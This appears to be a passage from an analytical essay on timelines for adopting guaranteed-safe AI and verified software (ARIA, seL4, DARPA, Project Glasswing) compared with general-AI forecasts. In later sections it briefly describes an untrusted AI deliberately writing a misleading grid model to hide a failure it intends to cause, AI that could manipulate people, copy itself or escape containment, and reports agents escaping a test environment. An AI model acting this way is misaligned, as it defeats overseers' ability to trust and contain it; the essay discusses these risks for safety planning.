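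The arguments that won over managers were also new. For decades, advocates had told companies that proofs were the best way to make software safe enough, but managers could see the cost and couldn't measure the benefit. The Amazon team argued instead that proofs would let engineers change a critical system quickly without breaking it. The new engine also turned out to be three times as fast as the old one. Guaranteed-safe AI may be hard to sell because its main attraction is safety. A certified grid controller will probably spread much faster if it also saves the operator money, which is one reason Dalrymple's 2024 plan required it to beat existing operations.

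If ARIA's tools are useful by the end of 2027, as Dalrymple expects, the first routine use would come at the end of 2032 with a five-year lag, or at the end of 2042 with a 15-year lag. First routine use here means one operator using one system.

### Where the years go

AI has changed integration with old systems more than any other step. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because somebody first has to work out what it was supposed to do. Anthropic's no-crash proofs for existing libraries show that AI can now get around this for simple properties. Better design also makes integration easier. Heiser describes an operating system built on seL4 for which a second-year student wrote a network driver in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. Machines in the field are harder to integrate with. An operator would probably want to run a new grid controller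 alongside the old one through at least one winter, and AI can't shorten that trial.

AI should also relieve the shortage of skilled people. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, and Heiser thinks a shortage of people who can design systems on seL4 is clearly holding seL4 back. A speaker at seL4's 2026 summit said that AI is rapidly making the tools easier to use, but argued that wide use depends far more on fitting the messy systems customers have than on stronger proofs.

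Certification involves more than paperwork. When engineers upgrade the software on an older weapon system, testing often takes 12 to 18 months. DARPA wants its tools to do more of the checking while engineers are still writing the code, and to generate evidence for the officials who approve a system for use. AI could prepare that evidence in days, but the officials would still have to understand it, and test pilots would still have to fly the aircraft. Approval can be slow even for a single number, as Ofgem's review of NESO's lower inertia limit shows.

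Procurement and liability depend on decisions that AI can't make for people. Buyers have to require proofs in their contracts and pay for them. Software makers have rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs cause. Fisher and colleagues suggest that if the law made companies in some industries liable for this damage, verification might become a very good investment. Without such a change, a company that ships quickly without proofs will usually beat one that waits for them.

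Adoption would also depend on trust in proofs made by others. Ammann writes in her thesis for ARIA that a proof is only as valuable as the set of parties willing to act on it. A regulator can rerun a proof checker, but it also needs to know that the proof concerns the program running on the machine, and the vendor may not want to show that program. Ammann suggests adapting cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information that proves it. These could protect the vendor's secrets, though the regulator would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions fit the real system.

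Certification and contracts therefore set a minimum time for adoption, much as human review does for specifications. If they take two of a project's five years, AI can't cut the total below two years unless institutions also change.

### The patching backlog of 2026

In computer security, AI has sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its most capable models to find and fix vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had entered 7,349 in its public ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had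 reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the flaws that maintainers knew about were marked as fixed.

The gap was also growing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. At that rate of fixing, the reported flaws would take almost 49 years to clear.

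The real situation is better than that. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched when the ledger showed only 202. The ledger covers only open-source software, and *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The partners seem to be coping well. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

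The difference is mostly due to staffing. Large companies can assign engineers to the work, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers who have to judge every report themselves. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Many reports are also wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, assessed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic also has a backlog, and by 8 October its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

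AI can write the fixes too, but not yet well enough for maintainers to accept them unread. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes an attacker could use or changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer who receives an AI-written patch has no quick way to tell whether it is correct.

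Proofs could speed up adoption. If a patch came with a machine-checked proof that it closed every route to the bug and left the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged, the maintainer would have to read only the specification. But the maintainer would first have to learn to read specifications, and to install and trust a proof checker. Otherwise, thousands of AI-written proofs could end up in the same queue as the bug reports.

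### Superhuman AI may arrive before ordinary AI has spread

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander compares two gaps that both begin when AI is intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The diffusion gap ends when AI actually does half of those jobs, and the superhuman gap ends when AI is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields.

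| | 25% chance it is shorter than | 50% chance it is shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion gap | 3 years | 10 years |
| Superhuman gap | 1 year | 4 years |

Alexander therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. The ten-year figure is a rough compromise. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for those jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. AI can also help with its own adoption by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. Alexander sees regulation as the main cause of delay, but notes that it has held back even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

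Certified AI would face the same obstacles, plus the work of agreeing on models and specifications. It would also have to compete with uncertified AI that companies could start using immediately. If certified tools became ready when Alexander's human-level AI did, superhuman AI would more likely than not arrive before even a five-year adoption lag ended.

A head start would help a great deal. Alexander gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2034. Adding four years gives 2038, so tools that worked in 2028 would have about ten years to spread. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, they might have no head start.

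### What could make adoption faster

A frightening attack might speed up adoption. In 2015 two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, with a journalist at the wheel, and disabled its transmission. Fisher and colleagues note that the demonstration revealed no fundamentally new weakness in cars, yet it led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Companies can move fast when they have to, but the manufacturer fixed the known problem and did not rebuild its software with proofs. After a crisis, people use whatever is ready, so an attack in 2028 would speed up the adoption of verified software much more than that of certified AI controllers.

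Regulators and insurers could act before a disaster. Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them. Insurers can change their prices faster than parliaments can change the law, but they would want evidence that verified systems lead to smaller losses, and there are still few such systems to provide it.

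The more convincing argument is that verifying a few critical components would be enough. Most software doesn't need a proof if a verified component separates it from anything dangerous, as the camera test on the quadcopter showed. One shared component can protect millions of people, so its developers have to persuade only a few organisations to adopt it. According to DARPA, about 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a standard public list involve parsers, the routines that read incoming data. Microsoft already uses verified parsers in Hyper-V, the software that keeps its cloud customers' virtual machines separate.

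Google's experience with Android suggests how quickly a less demanding change can work. The company began writing new code in languages that rule out memory errors and left most of the old code alone. Over six years, the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by such errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent, according to the National Academies. These languages guarantee far less than a full proof, but most of Google's developers needed only a few months to become comfortable with one of them.

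A lag of two or three years looks achievable for the most important cybersecurity components. The argument for such a short lag is much weaker for guaranteed-safe AI in the physical world. A verified parser works the same way in every country, but each grid, hospital and supply chain needs its own model, specification and approval.

### Signs of adoption before a crisis

These signs would be visible to outsiders. The thresholds and dates are judgement calls.

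| What to watch | Starting point | On track if | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trials | A 24-month project on the MQ-9 Reaper, announced in June 2025 | Testing of an upgrade takes under 12 months, and DARPA publishes the costs | End of 2027 |
| Fixes for reported flaws | About 4% marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger | Maintainers fix more than half within 90 days | End of 2027 |
| Independence from experts | Most seL4 deployments relied on its creators or their graduates | Three organisations deploy verified systems without such help | Mid-2028 |
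| Contracts | Congress told the Pentagon to study the methods | A large military or utility contract requires machine-checked proofs | End of 2028 |
| Insurance | An idea that Fisher and colleagues raised in 2017 | An insurer advertises lower prices for verified systems | End of 2028 |
| Reuse in the physical world | No certified AI controller on a national grid | A second grid operator adopts a certified controller after checking the proof against its own grid | End of 2030 |

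Reuse by a second operator would be more informative than the first deployment, because the first operator might have had years of free help from researchers, as many of seL4's early users did. The second deployment would show how much of the model and the approval process each new operator has to redo, and therefore whether the tenth deployment might take months or years.

The Reaper project should report first, in about mid-2027. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says the project will assess how resilient the resulting system is and how much money, time and expertise the work needed, and will turn the lessons into a guide for other programmes. DARPA is also exploring smaller 18-month projects in which attackers would test a system before and after engineers apply the tools. Another failed attack would add little to what Little Bird demonstrated in the last decade. It would be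 more useful to learn how many specialists the work needed and how many months passed before officials approved the software for use.

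## Does faster AI bring the tools forward too?

Most published forecasts have general AI arriving before anyone relies on guaranteed-safe AI. But better AI can do more of the work of developing the tools, so schedules based on human effort could be much too slow.

| Date | Safety tools | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Dalrymple expects useful modelling tools from ARIA by the end of the year | Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers |
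| 2028 | Latest date in the OAA roadmap for commitments from AI laboratories | Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the start of the year |
| 2029 | Latest date in the OAA roadmap for an international consortium | Irving expects full superintelligence by the middle of the year |
| 2032 | End of Dalrymple's original range for the OAA; first routine use of ARIA's tools if adoption takes five years | – |
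| 2038 | – | Ord's median for transformative AI |
| 2042 | First routine use of ARIA's tools if adoption takes 15 years | – |
| 2047 | – | Surveyed AI researchers give even odds that machines outperform humans at every task |
| 2052–2082 | Leahy's range for the OAA | – |

If Ord is right and adoption takes five years, the tools have about five years to spare. Under the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, AI could replace the researchers building the tools at about the time ARIA finishes its first usable version.

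Some of the dates for the tools already assume help from AI. Dalrymple's range for the OAA was based on AI writing most of the world model, so moving it earlier because AI is improving would partly count the same help twice.

### Twelve years of work in under four

Suppose the tools need 12 more years of work at the pace people managed without AI. Proofs account for 5 of those years, modelling and specification for 4, and adoption for 3. AI then makes the proofs 20 times as fast, modelling and specification 4 times as fast, and adoption 1.2 times as fast. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the parts interact:

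$$\frac{5}{20} + \frac{4}{4} + \frac{3}{1.2} = 0.25 + 1 + 2.5 = 3.75 \text{ years}$$

Work that began in January 2027 would finish in about September 2030 instead of at the end of 2038. Adoption's share of the work would rise from a quarter to two thirds.

Given the proofs of 2026, a factor of 20 looks cautious for ordinary software, though it would be generous for large neural networks. The factor of 4 is closer to a guess, because there is no audited, AI-written model of a working power grid to check it against. Adoption gets the smallest factor because AI can't shorten a trial that has to run all winter.

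| Change to the example | Total | Adoption's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 years | 67% |
| Proofs take no time at all | 3.5 years | 71% |
| Modelling and specification speed up only 2 times | 4.75 years | 53% |
| Modelling and specification don't speed up | 6.75 years | 37% |
| Adoption speeds up 2 times | 2.75 years | 55% |
| Adoption would take 10 years without AI | 9.6 years | 87% |

Perfect provers would save only three months, whereas speeding up adoption by a factor of 2 instead of 1.2 would save a year. An operator could also save a year by starting approvals and staff training a year before the model was finished. Either change alone would cut the total to 2.75 years.

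The same AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose that without help from AI, general AI would take 8 years and the tools would take 12. If AI makes AI research twice as fast, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, general AI arrives in 4 years, three months after the tools. If AI makes AI research four times as fast, general AI arrives in 2 years. The tools then arrive too late however much AI speeds up proofs and modelling, because adoption alone takes 2.5 years.

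AI research has slow steps of its own, but they may be much shorter. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead allowed for unknown steps that must happen one after another. In a quarter of his simulations, he required the move from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts to take at least six months. Adoption takes five times that long in the illustration.

### When fast AI always means fast tools

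It is tempting to think that if AI speeds up both sides, the tools are safe from being overtaken. A second illustration shows why this need not be true. Suppose general AI arrives in 2028, 2031 or 2036, each equally likely, and the tools are ready in 2029, 2032 or 2040, also equally likely. There are nine combinations:

| | Tools in 2029 | Tools in 2032 | Tools in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in 2028** | AI first by 1 year | AI first by 4 years | AI first by 12 years |
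| **AI in 2031** | Tools first by 2 years | AI first by 1 year | AI first by 9 years |
| **AI in 2036** | Tools first by 7 years | Tools first by 4 years | AI first by 4 years |

If the two dates are independent, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the tools come first in three of them. If fast AI always means fast tools, only the combinations on the diagonal remain, from AI in 2028 and tools in 2029 at the top left to AI in 2036 and tools in 2040 at the bottom right. The tools never come first in these combinations, because they trail AI by one, one and four years.

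The average delay is two years with or without the link. The link removes both the lucky cases, in which AI stalls while work on the tools continues, and the worst ones, such as a 12-year wait. This makes a short pause more useful. If developers could hold general AI back for one year while existing models kept working on the tools, the tools would be ready in time in two of the three linked cases, compared with five of the nine unlinked ones. Bringing every tool date forward by two years would have the same effect.

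Faster AI would probably bring proofs forward but have much less effect on when the tools are adopted, since how quickly regulators act doesn't depend much on the latest model. If so, the tools would fall furthest behind when AI advances fastest.

Planners also can't wait to find out which case they are in. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028 and his colleague Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out in August that the two forecasts had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was by then less than two and a half years away.

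### Could AI that is almost general finish the tools?

Proponents have long counted on better AI, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition in 2025 for that reason. Ammann had made the case that January in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepted that the approach could be ready in time only if people learned to write models and specifications much faster than they ever had. AI assistants could draft parts of a model, search the scientific literature for hypotheses, and show experts the most surprising consequences of their own models.

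She had little evidence at the time. AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems for proof assistants, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and an experimental system called WorldCoder was writing simple world models as code. She has turned out to be right about proofs, sooner than most people expected, but modelling has not had a comparable breakthrough.

One researcher commenting on Ammann's post called the approach "antifragile to next year's language models", meaning that better models strengthen it. Another said that several researchers had deliberately focused on the concepts and planned to use AI for the labour later. This was sensible, since anyone who spent 2024 writing proofs by hand would have gained little from it by now. It also means that the plan's schedule has always depended on how fast AI improves.

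#### A deadline with two edges

Proponents add that the tools need to be ready only for the most dangerous systems. The range Ammann has in mind starts with AI that can greatly help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm. Further up the range, AI may be able to manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself to other computers or improve itself. The range ends with AI that can discover new physical principles by computation alone and exploit them, possibly defeating a container designed around known physics.

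This deadline is easier to meet than the arrival of general AI, but how much easier depends on how long AI stays in the range. If AI crosses the range in two years and the tools take 3.75 years, work has to be well under way almost two years before AI reaches the lower edge. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that some models are already close to the lower edge or past it.

Ammann didn't think that AI able to use formal methods would mean a sudden jump to superintelligence, because AI already had early versions of those skills and no jump had happened. She has been right so far. AI proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in August 2026, and people still run the companies that built that AI. But AI research has sped up since she wrote, so what had happened by 2024 is now weaker evidence of how long the next stage will last.

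#### Is the AI that could do it already the danger?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would transform modelling and specification in time. He took general AI to mean the equivalent of a human expert, and pointed out that human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and related problems without getting close to the models that guaranteed-safe AI needs. Even a thousand times as many experts might not be enough. He thought major help would come only from superintelligence, if at all, and that by then it would be too late.

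This argument is too strong, because a thousandfold increase in expert labour would transform almost any field limited by labour. The argument works where progress is limited by something else, such as slow experiments or missing measurements, so it is persuasive for human biology but much less so for a power grid, whose equations engineers already know.

It is harder to answer Kolly and Segerie's worry that the OAA needed AI already close to general. They hoped such AI could help build the world model before becoming too dangerous. But they thought OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to use AI to do safety research, might be more realistic, because AI would be able to help with that research well before it could write the world model.

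A commenter on Ammann's post argued more bluntly that most of the proposals don't really work without AI so good that it would make the plan irrelevant, but thought the work on computer security was worth saving.

Suppose that, in the first illustration, modelling gets its fourfold speed-up only when almost-general AI arrives, three years from now. AI finishes the proofs in three months, and people then spend 2.75 years modelling at the old pace. The remaining modelling would take another 1.25 years at that pace, but takes about four months with the new AI. Adoption then takes 2.5 years. The total is 5.8 years, so the tools come into use nearly three years after the AI that helped finish them.

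Much therefore depends on how much modelling people can do with AI that is already in use. Dalrymple has been unusually optimistic about this. A sceptical reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explainer recalled disagreeing with him about whether AI built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory for a year without human help, at more than a tenth of normal productivity. The reviewer was very doubtful. If Dalrymple is right that older models can do far more than people ask of them, developers could build the tools with models whose faults they know well instead of the newest ones. A trial would settle this better than argument. A team could spend a year using a late-2026 AI model to help engineers model a small grid, and then test the grid model's predictions on new data.

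### Will the models stay steerable through 2030?

The proof checker catches invalid proofs, but it can't detect a deliberately misleading world model. An untrusted AI could write a grid model that leaves out the one type of failure it intends to cause, and the proofs about that model would all be valid. Ammann therefore wants narrow systems that assist human experts, not AI that writes world models on its own.

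This is why ARIA's open question, whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", matters for the schedule. Ammann plans to keep watching how well today's alignment methods work as AI becomes more capable or developers change how they build it. The question covers the years after ARIA's programme ends, when the tools are supposed to spread.

It also covers nearly all of the 3.75 years in the first illustration. Suppose AI models stopped being trustworthy enough for modelling after six months. AI would have finished the proofs in the first three months and a year's worth of modelling in the next three. People would have to do the other three years of modelling, which would raise the total to six years.

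Unreliable AI might delay general AI too. Halstead suggested in August that weaknesses in AI's judgement and alignment could hold back the automated coder. If so, the deadline would move back along with the tools, though the tools would probably lose more time. When an AI cuts corners in AI research, the resulting model often scores badly within days, whereas a flaw in a grid model could go unnoticed for years until a rare failure exposed it.

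### Speeding up defence on purpose

If the tools always trail AI by a year or two, speeding them up modestly could let them arrive first. Defensive acceleration, or "def/acc", is the idea of developing protective technologies faster than the dangerous ones they guard against. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even small speed-ups matter when AI is advancing quickly, because a protective ability can then arrive before the threat it addresses. One group can usually speed up a protective technology alone, while slowing a dangerous one often requires many parties to agree.

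Forethought expects outside effort to bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, because companies are already working on them. Others could come many months or even years earlier. For guaranteed-safe AI, this suggests spending less on proofs, since companies already compete to build the best AI for mathematics and programming. Few companies will pay for public models of electricity demand, examples of flawed specifications or training for regulators. Forethought's suggested methods include collecting specialised data, persuading whoever controls computing power to reserve some for protective work, and preparing institutions to adopt the resulting tools.

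Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes how such efforts can fail. The market may catch up anyway, or a new generation of AI may make the work obsolete. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning team would have faced both risks. Good datasets tend to stay useful longer than software written around one model.

Work on the tools could also bring general AI closer. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on ARIA's tools, and a model that learns to prove things about software may also become better at AI research. If this training brought the tools forward by a year and general AI by three months, the tools would gain nine months on general AI, but they would lose nine months if the figures were reversed. Forethought advises weighing the effect on general AI against the benefit, but for ARIA's tools the size of each is a guess.

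#### Attackers may benefit first

In cybersecurity, where ARIA now wants results first, the same AI advance can help attackers and defenders at different times. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI favours attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, gives one reason for an early advantage. AI systems still fail in unpredictable ways, and failures matter less to attackers, especially those who don't mind collateral damage. An attacker can keep trying with AI that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't use a defence that shuts down its own computers one time in ten.

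One response is differential access, which means giving defenders powerful models before attackers can get them. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* recommends using it to find and fix flaws in the commercial software that governments depend on. The paper cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. If that pace held through the 2.5 years of adoption in the first illustration, those capabilities would double seven or eight times before the verified tools were in use.

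Access alone won't close the gap, as the backlog of unfixed flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows. IAPS also wants standards and automated systems that turn access to models into defences. Moulange similarly argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that funders should choose the areas that matter most, develop the protective technology there first, and plan in advance how defenders will use it. Planning for use is the most relevant step for the tools, because adoption takes up most of the remaining time.

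#### Starting with the container

Securing computers could also help with the wider problem. One commenter on Ammann's post argued that even a company with a well-aligned AI could lose its advantage if a hostile state stole a copy and used it for something else. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says this is no substitute for AI safety work and couldn't compete as an alternative to general AI.

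Guaranteed-safe tools can work alongside ordinary AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers powerful AI plausible by 2030, so it concentrates on safety measures that developers can easily add to their existing training methods. A verified container around an ordinary AI model suits that approach much better than a certified controller with its own world model, because the model inside can stay as it is and the proof covers only the software that confines it. Such containers used to be too expensive to verify, but AI has made proofs cheaper. OpenAI, whose agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, would be an obvious first customer.
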